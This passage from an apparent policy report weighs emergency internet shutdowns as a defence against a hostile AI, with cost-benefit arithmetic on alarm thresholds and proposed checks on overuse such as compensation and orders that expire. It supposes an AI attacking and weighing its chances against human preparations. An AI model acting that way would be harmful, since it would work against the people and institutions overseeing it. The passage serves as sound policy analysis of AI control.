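Gruetzemacher argues that officials who expect manageable harm from a shutdown are more likely to authorise it when it is needed, so preparation also reduces the risk of catastrophe. In this report's terms, acting sooner raises e. Gruetzemacher offers reasoning rather than data, but the argument is consistent with how readily governments order short, cheap internet shutdowns to prevent exam cheating. Gruetzemacher also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI from attacking. This is more speculative because it assumes the AI would know about the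 preparations and weigh its chances as people expect.

The exam shutdowns also illustrate the main objection to making shutdowns cheaper, which is that officials may order them too often. Suppose preparation reduces the cost of a blackout from $150 billion to $30 billion. If the avoidable damage is $2 trillion and the blackout's effectiveness is 0.5, the chance that an alarm is real needs to be only 3%, instead of 15%, for a blackout to be worthwhile. If one alarm a decade has a chance above 15% of being real and nine more have a chance between 3% and 15%, the country goes from one blackout a decade to ten, and its total cost doubles to $300 billion.

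That isn't necessarily a mistake. If the nine extra alarms have an average 8% chance of being real, those blackouts would cost $270 billion and prevent an expected $720 billion of damage. The danger is that officials will also act on alarms with less than a 3% chance of being real, or use the same powers against protesters, because other people bear the cost. They would be less tempted if the department that gives the order had to pay compensation from its own budget. Making orders expire after a few days would also help, because officials would have to justify each extension. The House bill sets no end date for an emergency order, so a company could get its service back only by persuading the secretary or a court.
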